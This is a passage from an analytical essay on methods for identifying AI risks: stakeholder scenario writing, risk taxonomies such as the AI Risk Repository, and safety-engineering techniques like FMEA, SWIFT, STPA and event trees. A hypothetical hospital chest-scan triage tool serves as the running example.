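However, a story follows only one course of events, which the writer chooses. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) quote an earlier researcher's warning that scenarios are "always selective and political". Hospital staff who read the story about the emergency doctor might add an on-screen warning and feel safer, although the warning would not help a patient whose scan has waited a month. A vivid story may also make an event seem more likely than it is.

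According to the *Guidebook on Scenario-Based Sociotechnical Envisioning*, the aim is to imagine outcomes that can guide present action, and the scenarios don't have to be accurate predictions. This answers the objection that most scenarios never come true, but not the objection that they are selective. The obvious remedy for selectivity is to collect many stories from different people.

### Affected people know things that experts may not

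Published lists of AI harms mostly come from literature reviews and expert panels. Someone who works in a newsroom may know better than the reviewers or panelists how an editor behaves when advertising income falls. Kieslich and colleagues hoped to bring out this kind of knowledge through stories, without first giving people categories.

They recruited 156 people living in the European Union through an online panel. A third were ordinary news consumers, a third had worked as journalists, copywriters or other content creators, and a third worked in information technology. An earlier trial had shown that people struggled to invent characters unlike themselves, so the researchers told each group to write about a main character in its own role. They paid each person £11, with a £2 bonus for the best tenth of the stories. They later removed 20 off-topic stories and 17 that showed at least two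 signs of haste or machine writing, which left 119.

Two researchers separately read the same 30 stories, noted every impact and then agreed on a common coding scheme. One of them coded the remaining stories, adding new impacts as they appeared, and all three researchers then reviewed the excerpts. They identified fifty impacts in ten themes, such as labour, well-being, media quality and social cohesion. The total depends partly on how finely the coders divided the impacts. Media quality alone accounts for sixteen, with sensationalism, clickbait and superficiality counted separately, while fake news and misinformation count as one.

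The researchers compared these impacts with published lists for language models and image generators, and found overlap on misinformation, deliberate misuse and security. The stories added more about media workers' economic position and the choices they face. In one story, a journalist called Alejandro must decide whether to use a system that may be unreliable or spend longer doing his own research. Earlier lists already included harm from automation, so on job loss the stories mostly added detail about how it could happen and what it could do to the quality of news.

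The groups also differed. Consumers wrote more about well-being and trust, and only they mentioned mental harm. Content creators focused on the quality of journalism, and developers favoured technical remedies. All three groups wrote about jobs, politics, legal rights, education and social cohesion. Kieslich and colleagues take the differences as evidence that an assessment needs people in several roles, which is plausible. But the instructions may have produced some of the differences, because a developer told to write about a developer will naturally mention technical problems. A better test would have had some developers write about news consumers and some consumers write about developers.

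If people in different roles describe different risks, the list depends on who takes part. Of the 119 writers, 106 identified as White and 84 had at least a bachelor's degree. Participants may also repeat what they have read or watched. Kieslich and colleagues note that disinformation and job losses were already prominent in public debate. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) describe dystopian ideas from science fiction as pervasive in popular culture. They interviewed young adults to study how such fiction affects what people can imagine and what they expect.

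A second study, *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024), had a more mixed group of participants. It analysed stories by 106 people in the United States, who could describe good or bad effects of personal chatbots. Harmful effects appeared in 59 per cent of the stories by White participants and 44 per cent of those by other participants. The researchers had not expected this, given the evidence that AI can discriminate against people of colour, and they call the result exploratory because the sample was small. It does suggest that an assessor can't safely guess what a group would say without asking. The study also revealed a practical problem, which is that participants may submit stories written by a chatbot, and these reveal little about the participants' own lives. A detector flagged 16 stories as probably machine-written, and 14 of the writers withdrew when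 the researchers contacted them.

Defenders reply that expert lists also depend on who takes part, and that experts have their own biases. This is fair, but it only helps if the people who run scenario exercises bring in non-experts. Barnett and colleagues reviewed 59 papers on scenarios about emerging technology, published between 2015 and January 2025 in a large library of computing research. In 64 per cent of the papers, people without professional expertise in the technology wrote or judged the scenarios. In the most common arrangement, researchers only consulted participants, for instance by asking them to rate scenarios that experts had written. Participants controlled the whole process in five papers.

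Ten of the 59 papers mainly aimed to anticipate threats and risks. According to the review's tables, experts alone wrote the scenarios in five of these, and non-experts alone in only one. Participants controlled the process in none of them. So the argument from affected people's knowledge is a better description of what scenarios could do than of how computing researchers usually look for risks.

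### Open questions can reach risks that nobody has named

Somebody has to think of a risk before it can go on a checklist. *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026) therefore calls on regulators and companies to go "beyond compliance and checklist exercises" when they assess systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights or to society as a whole. It proposes that people from different backgrounds imagine how a technology could affect life in a particular social setting, and that assessors use the results to look for impacts before they occur. The proposal comes with a guidebook for scientists and policymakers. The paper presents the approach as one tool among several, intended to complement existing assessments.

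The chatbot stories offer some support. Several writers asked what people should keep doing for themselves when a machine can do it. According to Kieslich and colleagues, this concern goes beyond the tangible and measurable risks in earlier assessments. One writer thought chatbots might lead people to abandon religion, and another predicted a falling birth rate as users became isolated. The stories don't show how likely these effects are, but an assessor could investigate the first by interviewing religious groups.

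The questions were less open than they look, though. Before writing, participants in the news study read about generative AI's problems with accuracy, attribution and bias, and all three were among the fifty impacts. The chatbot participants read about privacy, and several of them wrote about privacy violations. Neither study had a comparison group that worked from a checklist, so neither can show that people would have missed the other impacts without writing a story. Broad headings may not be enough, since the language model GPT-4, given only the ten themes from the news study, left out some of the specific impacts in nine of them (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), *Simulating Policy Impacts*).

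Researchers seem to have done little to test the method itself. Barnett and colleagues sorted the 59 papers by their main aim, such as learning what users need or provoking ethical reflection, and none of the five groups is for studies that test scenarios against another method. The review records who judged the scenarios, but not how many studies checked whether the scenarios had identified the right risks. Some of the support it reports is simply enthusiasm, as when a participant asked after one exercise, "Why the heck didn't we think like this before?"

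An open question also has no natural end. A checklist is finished when the assessor reaches the last item, but a team can always write another scenario. If it has a deadline, it may stop when the meeting ends and could then wrongly assume that it has found all the risks.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species, and one of their methods would help here. If Q impacts each appear in only one of T stories, the next story will add roughly Q ÷ T new impacts on average. At least three harms appeared only once in the 106 chatbot stories: the loss of religion, the falling birth rate and a deeper division of society. Three divided by 106 is about 0.03, so a researcher could expect at least one new harm in every 35 or so further stories. A team can decide in advance what rate is too low to justify the effort and stop when the rate falls that low.

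This estimate assumes that the next writers resemble the earlier ones and get the same instructions, so it can't reveal a risk that such people rarely think of. None of the 119 news stories mentioned the environmental harms of AI, although expert lists do. If one writer in forty had been inclined to mention them, the chance of no mention in 119 stories would have been only about 5 per cent. Another hundred stories from the same kinds of people would probably have added little on this point. Kieslich and colleagues think their wording may have contributed to the gap because it directed attention to the news environment, and they recommend using expert-led methods as well. For the chest-scan tool, a team could collect stories from radiologists until new risks become rare, then turn to emergency doctors, patients and staff at the outlying clinic, and then compare the results with a published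 list.

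## The case for starting from risk categories

An assessor can also start with the published list and write stories later, if at all. The assessor chooses a taxonomy, decides which entries apply to the system, and records each decision, with a test where one is possible. Suppose the hospital's list includes "unequal performance across groups". The team decides that this applies because the chest-scan tool ranks scans from both men and women. Without having to imagine a particular patient, the team can then check whether the tool ranks collapsed lungs equally high in both groups.

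### Areas of use and areas of risk

"Domain" can mean an area of use, such as healthcare or policing, or an area of risk, such as privacy. The EU AI Act's categories are mostly areas of use, so a developer can learn from them which rules apply but not what could go wrong. The chest-scan tool has only one area of use but could cause harm in many areas of risk.

In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) distinguish a use case from a use. A use case is an area such as "hiring and promotion", while a use is the specific problem that the AI should solve, such as analysing videos of job interviews. The use case alone points to some risks, such as bias, for which New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools. But it doesn't suggest the further risks that arise if an employer sends its interview analyses to other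 companies.

Risk lists also differ in whose losses they include. In *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, a blog post for the Alan Turing Institute, Leone de Castris compared four risk management frameworks and found two definitions of risk. One concerns the organisation's own objectives, so it leads to items such as fines and bad publicity. The other concerns harm to people, property and the environment. A hospital that used only the first could omit harm to a patient who waits a month and never complains. Leone de Castris combines the two in a baseline list, arguing that many AI applications share the same risks, but calls the list tentative and incomplete.

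### The AI Risk Repository

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) set out in *The AI Risk Repository* to combine the many existing lists of AI risks. They searched academic databases under rules fixed in advance, asked those documents' authors to suggest others, and followed citations in both directions. This gave them 43 documents that classify AI risks. By March 2025, their database had grown to 1,612 risks from 65 documents. It records each document's risks as that document presents them, so some risks are counted more than once. For example, 59 per cent of the documents include the leaking or inferring of sensitive information.

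To sort the entries, the researchers tried to place every risk in the existing classification that fitted best. When a risk did not fit, they changed the categories and tried again. They produced two taxonomies because broad causes, such as people creating dangerous AI by mistake, did not fit in the same scheme as narrow items, such as noisy training data.

The causal taxonomy asks three things about each risk: whether a human or an AI causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven domains:

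- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harms
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

These divide into 24 subdomains. Some name a harm, such as damage to the environment, while others name a hazard, such as a lack of robustness. The same course of events can therefore appear in two places, so the number of entries an assessor ticks is a poor measure of how dangerous a system is.

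The Repository can also be used to check how complete other lists are. On average, the documents mention only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest mentions 19. Koessler and Schuett advised companies to keep at least two taxonomies, but two may not be enough. Based on the share of documents that mention each subdomain, two documents picked at random would together mention about 13. A company would have to choose two that complement each other, or use the combined list. The 24 subdomains summarize the risks that earlier writers identified, so they omit any risk that all of those writers missed.

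### Deciding which entries apply

Spending one minute on each of the 1,612 risks would take an assessor about 27 hours. Going through the 24 subdomains is quicker, but each is so broad that someone still has to decide what it means for a particular system. Piorkowski and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected this step, producing many taxonomies and many tests for particular risks but little guidance on which risks matter for a given use. A model that occasionally writes false summaries may be harmless when it summarises film reviews for one person but dangerous when it summarises contracts.

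Piorkowski and colleagues set four requirements for a method of selecting risks. They had in mind foundation models, which are general-purpose models that many organisations adapt to their own needs. The method should consider risks from every part of the system, including its data, its model and the instructions people give it. Which risks are relevant should depend on how the system is used. Each risk should go to the people who can judge it, at the stage when they know enough to do so. People who know little about AI risk should be able to follow the method's questions.

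They then built a small version using five risks from an IBM taxonomy, including toxic output and personal information in data. A panel of five researchers, one of them an author of the paper, wrote 14 conditions under which one of these risks might arise, and the team turned the conditions into questions. The person who proposes the use answers one questionnaire, and data scientists answer two more, one when the organisation obtains a model and one when it deploys it. The answers produce a list of potential risks, which reviewers then examine using further details about the users and the people affected.

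One example is a question-answering system for a tourist visitor centre. Piorkowski and colleagues flag prompt injection, an attack in which someone words an input to make the model misbehave, because visitors type their own questions, can see the replies, and could be malicious. They would also flag toxic output if the model's documentation doesn't mention screening its training data for toxic content, because nothing shows that the risk is absent. They leave the final decision to the organisation.

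This is a sensible way to make a long list usable, but it has weaknesses. A single optimistic answer can remove a risk. A project owner who can't imagine a malicious tourist will answer no, and the questionnaire will not flag prompt injection. The method still depends on imagination here, although it requires much less than a blank page would. It also takes a lot of work to build. Five risks needed 14 conditions, so at the same rate 24 would need about 67, although an organisation could reuse them for later systems. Piorkowski and colleagues left out effects on jobs, communities and the environment, which don't belong to any one part of the system. They also did not test whether people who used the questionnaires found more of the relevant risks.

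### The chest-scan tool in 24 subdomains

If the hospital team spent three minutes on each subdomain, it would finish in 72 minutes. It could probably set several aside almost immediately. The tool writes no text, so it can't expose anyone to toxic content, and it has no obvious connection to weapons or mass propaganda. The table shows some of the subdomains that would need more thought.

| Subdomain | What the team might write | What it still has to find out |
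|---|---|---|
| Unequal performance across groups | The tool may detect urgent conditions less well in women if most of its training scans came from men | How accurate it is for each group of patients |
| Compromise of privacy | The supplier may keep copies of scans with names attached | Where the scans go and who can open them |
| Security vulnerabilities | An attacker may reach the hospital's network through the supplier's software updates | Who checks the updates |
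| Overreliance and unsafe use | Staff may trust the ranks too much | Which staff, and what they do as a result |
| Lack of capability or robustness | The tool may perform badly when conditions change | Which changes matter, such as a new scanner |
| Governance failure | Regulation may not keep up with the technology | What, if anything, the hospital can do about it |

The first three rows show the list at its best. The stories about the tool so far have all followed a patient through a queue, so a storyteller could easily leave out the supplier's copy of a scan. A team using the list would reach it within minutes. Environmental harm is also easy to leave out of a story, and none of the 119 writers in the news study mentioned it. With the list, the team would at least consider the extra electricity, though it may decide that the amount is trivial for one hospital tool.

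The last three rows are true of almost any AI system. "Overreliance" covers an emergency doctor who sends a patient home because of a low rank, but a team could tick the entry without thinking of that case. The causal taxonomy can make such entries specific enough to be very short scenarios. Under privacy, a human acting on purpose after deployment might be a clerk who looks up a neighbour's scan, while a human acting by mistake before deployment might be an engineer who leaves names in the training data.

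A team can also dismiss a relevant entry if it reads only the name and not the description. "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" sounds irrelevant to a program that sorts X-rays, but the description includes systems that act against their designers' goals because of how people built them. That arguably covers a tool that learned urgency from old waiting times and so ranks the outlying clinic's patients lower.

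The month-long wait, which was identified by asking what the worst case is when the tool works, has no obvious place in the taxonomy. A determined assessor could put it under governance failure or unfair distribution of benefits, but the descriptions of those subdomains concern regulators and the concentration of power, so someone reading them would be unlikely to think of the wait.

### Memory, experience, comparison and audit

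The best argument for a list is that people forget things they know. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to write down everything that had mattered to them in choosing a business school. The students then ticked the objectives that applied to them on a master list of 28 and marked the ones they had already written down. The 62 students who completed the task correctly ticked 13.6 objectives on average, but had thought of only 6 of them unaided. Some 71 per cent of the students had missed at least one of their own top five objectives.

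These were objectives, not risks, and a long list may tempt people to tick anything that sounds reasonable. But the students had recently made this decision and knew their own reasons better than anyone, while a hospital team has the harder job of imagining the effects of an unfamiliar tool.

People also remember a biased sample of harms. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe studies in which Americans judged how often various causes kill. They thought homicide killed more people than diabetes or stomach cancer, although diabetes killed about twice as many and stomach cancer about five times as many. Two newspapers had a similar bias, publishing about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease. People who write a worst case from memory may likewise favour sudden harms over slow ones, while a good checklist has separate entries for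 both.

Lists also preserve experience that no one on the team has. Slovic and colleagues name six ways in which experts overlook routes to disaster. One example comes from the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables were too close together. A hospital team that read this item might ask whether its manual backup uses the same computer network as the ranking tool. Another item is how people react to safety measures. Dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged building on the flood plain, so each flood did more damage. The hospital might similarly cut its night staff because the tool seems to have made nights safer.

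A shared list makes results easier to compare. If two hospitals go through the same 24 subdomains and only one reports a privacy risk, somebody can ask why. That difference would mean very little if each had written a story about a different patient. But comparison requires the hospitals to classify risks the same way. If one put a wrong rank under false information and the other put it under lack of robustness, they would appear to have found different risks.

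For the same reason, an auditor can check a list for omissions. The auditor can challenge "not applicable" beside privacy, but can't tell whether the author of a story that doesn't mention privacy considered it. Such checks would be useful for misuse, since Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. But an auditor can see only that the team answered, and an official can write "not applicable" 24 times without considering the risks. The audit also can't reveal a risk that the list leaves out.

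### The car that would not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people who use an incomplete list notice that something is missing and allow for it. They used a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an unwanted event down into its possible causes, for a car that fails to start. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems".

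Ninety-three college students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw a version without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. All of them were told that the main categories probably did not cover all possibilities. They then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch, including "all other problems".

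If people had allowed for the missing branches, they would have moved those branches' share to "all other problems". Students who saw the full tree gave 7.8 per cent to "other" and a combined 39 per cent to the starting system, ignition and mischief. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have given "other" about 46.8 per cent, but they gave it 14 per cent. Only 6.2 of the missing 39 percentage points, or 16 per cent, had moved to "other". Most of the rest went to the remaining branches, so the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 per cent.

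Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree, and sixteen saw the one without the branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | Expected share for "other" | Actual share | Missing probability that moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
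| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. Judging by the figures, the mechanics seem to have done somewhat better, although there were too few of them to be sure. They still gave "other" less than half of its expected share, on a subject they dealt with every day. The expected shares come from what similar people said when they saw the full tree, not from repair statistics, so the experiment shows that the groups were inconsistent but can't show which was closer to the truth.

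A second study gave the same result, and people who saw a shortened tree also thought the overall chance of a car failing to start was lower. A hospital with a short list of risks could therefore underestimate the total danger as well as overlook particular risks.

### Forgetting and other explanations

Doctors make a similar error with diagnoses. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 junior doctors at Stanford. Half of them estimated the probability of two named diagnoses and of "none of the above", which received 50 per cent on average. The others saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. These three and "none of the above" together received 69 per cent, although they covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. In another experiment, a longer list of diagnoses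 raised the share of medical students who would order a head scan from 20 to 32 per cent, so the wording affected decisions too.

People may forget causes they can't see. They could also reasonably assume that whoever drew the tree would have included the battery if it mattered. Or they might be unsure where a cause belongs, and put a loose cable under whichever branch is on the page. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested all three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. They varied how credible the cover story was, and looked separately at how people thought of causes and how they sorted them. Forgetting was a broad problem, and unclear categories made it worse. Trust in whoever drew the tree explained none of the effect.

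Memory can't fully explain this, though. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 experienced doctors about a patient with a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, such as dying in hospital or living for more than ten years. The average estimates for the four outcomes added up to 164 per cent, although the true probabilities must add up to 100. None of these doctors had forgotten that patients can survive, so naming an outcome must have made it seem more likely. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) gives a general account of such results: people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and usually give higher probabilities to more detailed descriptions.

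According to Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, people begin by dividing probability equally among the categories they see, and then adjust too little. This could explain part of the car result. With equal division, the three missing branches and "other" would together get four sevenths on the full tree, or 57 per cent, and "other" would get a quarter on the shortened one. That is a fall of 32 points, and any adjustment towards a fixed opinion would make it smaller. The students had clearly adjusted a good deal, since they gave mischief only 5 per cent, yet their estimates fell by 33 points with one shortened tree and 38 with the other. Equal division therefore probably can't account for the whole effect.

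### What the experiments imply for lists

The car experiment is usually, and rightly, taken as a warning against incomplete lists. Adding a line for "other risks" to a form does little to make people think of what the form leaves out, even if the instructions say that the list is incomplete. The average document in the AI Risk Repository covers 8 of 24 subdomains, so it resembles a heavily pruned fault tree.

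The comparison also shows that adding three branches to the shortened tree raised the probability that students gave to those problems and "other" from 14 to about 47 per cent. If people rely on what they are shown, a complete list should help them about as much as an incomplete one misleads them. Redelmeier and colleagues therefore advise doctors to break broad categories into specific possibilities and to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail.

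A single scenario is open to the same criticism as a short list, because it shows only one branch. Several scenarios reduce the problem only if they follow different branches.

Complete lists can also distort a team's sense of which risks matter. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch of a fault tree seemed more important when they split it into two. The Repository gives six subdomains to AI system safety and two to privacy and security. A team that spread its attention evenly over the subdomains would spend three times as long on system safety as on privacy and security, only because of how the researchers divided the subject. The hospital should therefore decide separately from the list which risks matter most.

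The car experiment can't show whether an incomplete list is worse than no list for identifying risks. Participants estimated the shares of causes but did not have to list any themselves, and no group worked without a tree.

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, came closer, because their participants had to write the items. The researchers first surveyed students about why they had missed so many of their own objectives in choosing a poster. About half said they had thought too narrowly, and about a third said they had not thought hard enough. The main experiments tested remedies for both problems. Category names led people to write more objectives of the same quality. Other aids, including sample objectives, helped less.

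Directly challenging people to do better also worked when they were warned that important objectives were missing. This method needs no taxonomy, so some of the benefit of a list may come from making people continue after they think they have finished. The hospital could combine the two methods by giving its team the names of the seven domains, collecting the answers, and then telling the team that it has missed something important and must look again.

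## The case for deriving scenarios from a model of the system

Safety engineers agree with advocates of storytelling that harm results from a course of events, but they think an assessor should derive it from a model of the system rather than invent it from scratch or wait for the name of a risk category to suggest it. They first describe the system as a series of steps, a set of parts, or a group of people and machines that control one another. Then they ask the same few questions about every piece and build the scenarios from the answers.

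A diagram is useful largely because it directs attention to the mundane parts of a system. A team telling a story about the chest-scan tool will probably follow a patient, and a team going through the 24 subdomains may write "a new scanner" under lack of robustness and move on. Neither team has much reason to consider how a scan gets from the outlying clinic to the hospital. A team working from a diagram has to consider it if the courier is on the diagram. Like a checklist, and unlike storytelling, this approach also has a clear end and lets an auditor check for omissions.

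Someone still has to imagine the answers, but the questions are narrower. "What happens if this scan arrives eight hours late?" is easier to answer well than "What could go wrong with the tool?"

### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team divides the system into parts and works out how each part could fail. Engineers have used the method since the 1940s, and it is popular in parts of healthcare. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covered 62 studies, 48 of which used FMEA.

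Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe the steps. The team lists what each part of the system, or each step of the process, has to do. For every item it lists the failure modes, meaning the ways in which that item could go wrong. It describes the effect of each failure mode and scores its severity from 1 to 10. It then looks for the cause and scores how likely that is, and notes what might reveal the failure in time. On this last scale, 10 means that the failure is very hard to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number:

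RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The team deals with the highest numbers first. Only the early steps belong to risk identification, because scoring is a form of risk analysis.

Suppose the hospital's team has reached the function "rank the scan by urgency". The tool might give no rank, rank only some of the scans, mark too many as urgent, or do something unintended, such as ranking one clinic's patients lower. Another failure mode is ranking a collapsed lung as routine. The patient could die, so the team scores severity as 9. The cause might be an update that changes the scanner's images, which is uncommon, so occurrence scores 3. Nothing would reveal the problem until a radiologist happened to read the scan, so detection scores 8, and the risk priority number is 9 × 3 × 8 = 216. If staff ran a few scans with known answers through the tool every morning, detection might fall to 2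 and the risk priority number to 54.

FMEA is good at finding this kind of problem. But like any analysis of failure, it will miss the month-long wait for low-ranked scans unless the team's list of functions includes a maximum acceptable wait.

### The structured what-if technique

The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is a quicker alternative. A facilitator takes a group through a diagram of the work, using guide words and prompts to ask what would happen if each step departed from normal practice. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) describes a workshop where one of the steps examined was obtaining the list of patients for a clinic. The facilitators asked what would happen if staff did not obtain the list, then asked about the effects. The group ended with a list of risks ranked by severity.

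For the chest-scan tool, one step might be "the clinic sends its scans to the hospital". The facilitator asks, "What if they arrive late?" A radiographer answers that the courier comes once a day, at 5 p.m., so a scan taken at 9 a.m. waits eight hours before the tool can rank it, however urgent it is. The group records this delay and suggests sending the scans electronically.

Unlike an ordinary what-if study, SWIFT takes many of its questions from the system diagram rather than a prepared list, so the group can find a problem that no earlier team has had. The group still needs someone who knows practical details, such as when the courier comes.

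### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) because they thought methods like FMEA missed an important class of accident. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that engineers designed the older methods to predict accidents caused by isolated component failures. In many modern systems, however, the danger comes from unsafe interactions between components that are all working correctly.

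The analysis has four steps. The team first decides which losses it wants to prevent and which states of the system could lead to them. It then draws the control structure, showing who or what gives instructions to whom and what feedback comes back. Next, it takes each instruction, or control action, and asks when it would be unsafe:

- if nobody gives it
- if somebody gives the wrong one
- if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
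- if it stops too soon or goes on too long

Finally, the team works out how each unsafe control action could come about. These explanations are the scenarios.

For the chest-scan tool, the loss could be a patient's death from an untreated illness, and the dangerous state could be a scan left unread for weeks. The diagram shows the tool ordering the queue, radiologists reading from it, and managers adding reading sessions when it gets too long. The team considers what happens if managers don't add a session when they should. It checks what feedback the managers get and finds that they receive the average wait for urgent scans each week. That figure looks excellent, so the managers believe the queue is under control, even though sixty patients are waiting at the bottom of it.

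This is the same month-long backlog that had no obvious place among the 24 subdomains. To remedy it, the analysis suggests showing managers the longest wait as well as the average. But the example is a little too neat, because it comes from someone who already knew about the backlog. A real team might draw only the scanner, the tool and the radiologists. It would then have no control action for the managers and would probably miss the problem.

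### Event trees

A team that has found a scenario can use an event tree to estimate how likely it is. The tree starts from one event and branches each time a safeguard works or fails. Suppose the tool ranks 20 collapsed lungs a year as routine. The radiographer who took the scan notices the problem in 70 per cent of cases. If the radiographer misses it, a radiologist reads the scan within an hour in 80 per cent of cases. If that doesn't happen either, staff notice that the patient is getting worse in 90 per cent of cases.

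| What happens | Calculation | Cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| The radiographer notices | 20 × 0.7 | 14 |
| A radiologist reads the scan within an hour | 20 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Staff notice that the patient is getting worse | 20 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 1.08 |
| Nobody acts in time | 20 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.12 |

The last row amounts to about one patient every eight years. The calculation uses the same failure rates for every case, though, and all three safeguards are likely to be weaker on a badly staffed night. Suppose 5 of the 20 cases fall on such nights, when the safeguards fail 60, 50 and 25 per cent of the time. In the other 15 cases they fail 20, 10 and 5 per cent of the time. Each safeguard's average failure rate is the same as before, but the expected number of patients whom nobody helps in time is now:

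5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.25 + 15 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.39

That is about one patient every two and a half years, more than three times the earlier figure. Touzet and colleagues criticize published estimates of AI risks because they tend to overlook such dependencies. They want analysts to estimate probabilities from the links between the steps of a scenario, instead of developing the scenario and estimating the probabilities separately.

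### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Nuclear and aerospace engineers use event trees as part of probabilistic risk assessment, in which they trace the routes to an accident and estimate how likely and how harmful each one is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* changes the method to suit general-purpose AI, which has little history of accidents and no neat list of components with known failure rates. In place of a parts diagram, assessors start from a taxonomy with four main categories:

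- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as expertise in biology that could help someone cause harm
- affordances, meaning the access, tools and surroundings that let the system act
- impact domains, meaning the parts of people's lives, society and the natural world that could suffer

Assessors take one entry at a time and imagine it at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged. They look for harm from incompetence and from competence, where the system succeeds at something people don't want. In a deeper assessment, they also consider pairs of entries, since two harmless abilities can be dangerous together.

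The assessors then build a pathway from the entry to a harm, working either forwards with an event tree or backwards with a fault tree, the kind of diagram Fischhoff and colleagues used for the car that would not start. A separate table lists ways a risk can spread or grow along the pathway. Two of these fit the month-long backlog quite well: "allocation", where a system's part in distributing resources leaves some people short, and "accumulation", where small harms add up over time. An assessor who applied both to the chest-scan tool could plausibly identify the risk to patients at the bottom of the queue.

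Finally, the assessors place each scenario in a likelihood band and a severity band, and a matrix converts the two into a risk level from 0 to 9. If every patient who doesn't get help in time dies, the first event tree gives about an 11 per cent chance of at least one death in a year, and the second gives about 32 per cent. Both fall in the top likelihood band, which runs from 1 in 10 to certainty. One death falls in the lowest severity band, so both trees give a risk level of 4. Broad bands are sensible when nobody knows the probability of an unprecedented event, but a hospital deciding whether to pay for another radiologist at night would learn more from the event trees than from the risk level.

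Combining a taxonomy with pathways is a reasonable way to address the weaknesses of each. The taxonomy gives assessors a starting point, and the pathway requires them to explain how the harm would happen. Risk assessment specialists who reviewed the method liked the step-by-step breakdown and the option to work in either direction. However, the accompanying workbook had only reached early user testing, and its developers deferred studies of how many hazards it finds. They also warn that assessors may fixate on the examples in the tables and overlook more unusual risks.

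### Two workshops at the same clinic

Potts and colleagues compared SWIFT with a healthcare version of FMEA in a community service in north London, where pharmacists monitor patients on the blood-thinning drug warfarin. They held one workshop for each method, each with a different group of three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, none of whom had used such methods before. The same facilitators ran both workshops on one day, starting with SWIFT, and both groups worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks.

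Two researchers then compared the lists. At first they agreed only moderately on which risks matched, so they added a category for partial matches and settled their differences by discussion.

| | SWIFT | Healthcare FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of workshop | 2 hours | 6 hours, including lunch |
| Risks identified | 61 | 72 |
| Also on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly on the other list | 11 | 14 |
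| Not on the other list | 33 | 42 |

The match counts differ slightly because one risk on one list could match two on the other. If a partial match counts as half, the workshops together found about 110 different risks. SWIFT found about 55 per cent of them and FMEA about 65 per cent. A service that ran only one workshop would have missed a large share of the risks that ten of its own people could name in a day.

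The experiment can't show that SWIFT and FMEA find different kinds of risk, because different people attended each workshop and one workshop lasted much longer. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier test by Shebl and colleagues in which two groups used FMEA on the same process, and only a few risks appeared on both lists. Much of the difference between the SWIFT and FMEA results could therefore come from the groups rather than the methods. A study would need several groups using each method to separate the two effects.

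Potts and colleagues also compared the lists with earlier investigations of critical incidents, staff interviews and discussions at the service's governance board. The comparison was qualitative, so there is no figure for how many past incidents each workshop had anticipated. They used the overlap between the workshops to estimate how many risks both had missed, but the earlier investigations give a better idea of what those risks were. Poor communication with other services, especially family doctors, had been a key problem in those investigations and was largely absent from both lists. Neither group mentioned needle safety or hygiene, although the clinics took blood samples. Both groups also failed to mention that a patient's own paper record might disagree with the electronic one.

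The first omission probably happened because the diagram showed only work under the service's direct control, whereas the most serious risks seemed to arise when patients moved between services. The FMEA group did raise the general problem of whether patients understood their treatment, but set it aside because it did not fit the structure, and the final list covered only whether patients understood a new dose. This is awkward for the safety engineers' argument, because the diagram was supposed to guide people's attention but also gave them a reason to drop a good idea.

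Potts and colleagues recommend writing down such ideas and regularly reviewing whether the boundary should move. They also suggest that a diagram of a service's purposes might work better than a diagram of its tasks in order. For the chest-scan tool, a task diagram might end when the radiologist signs the report, while a purpose diagram would include making sure that someone tells the patient.

### Other comparisons

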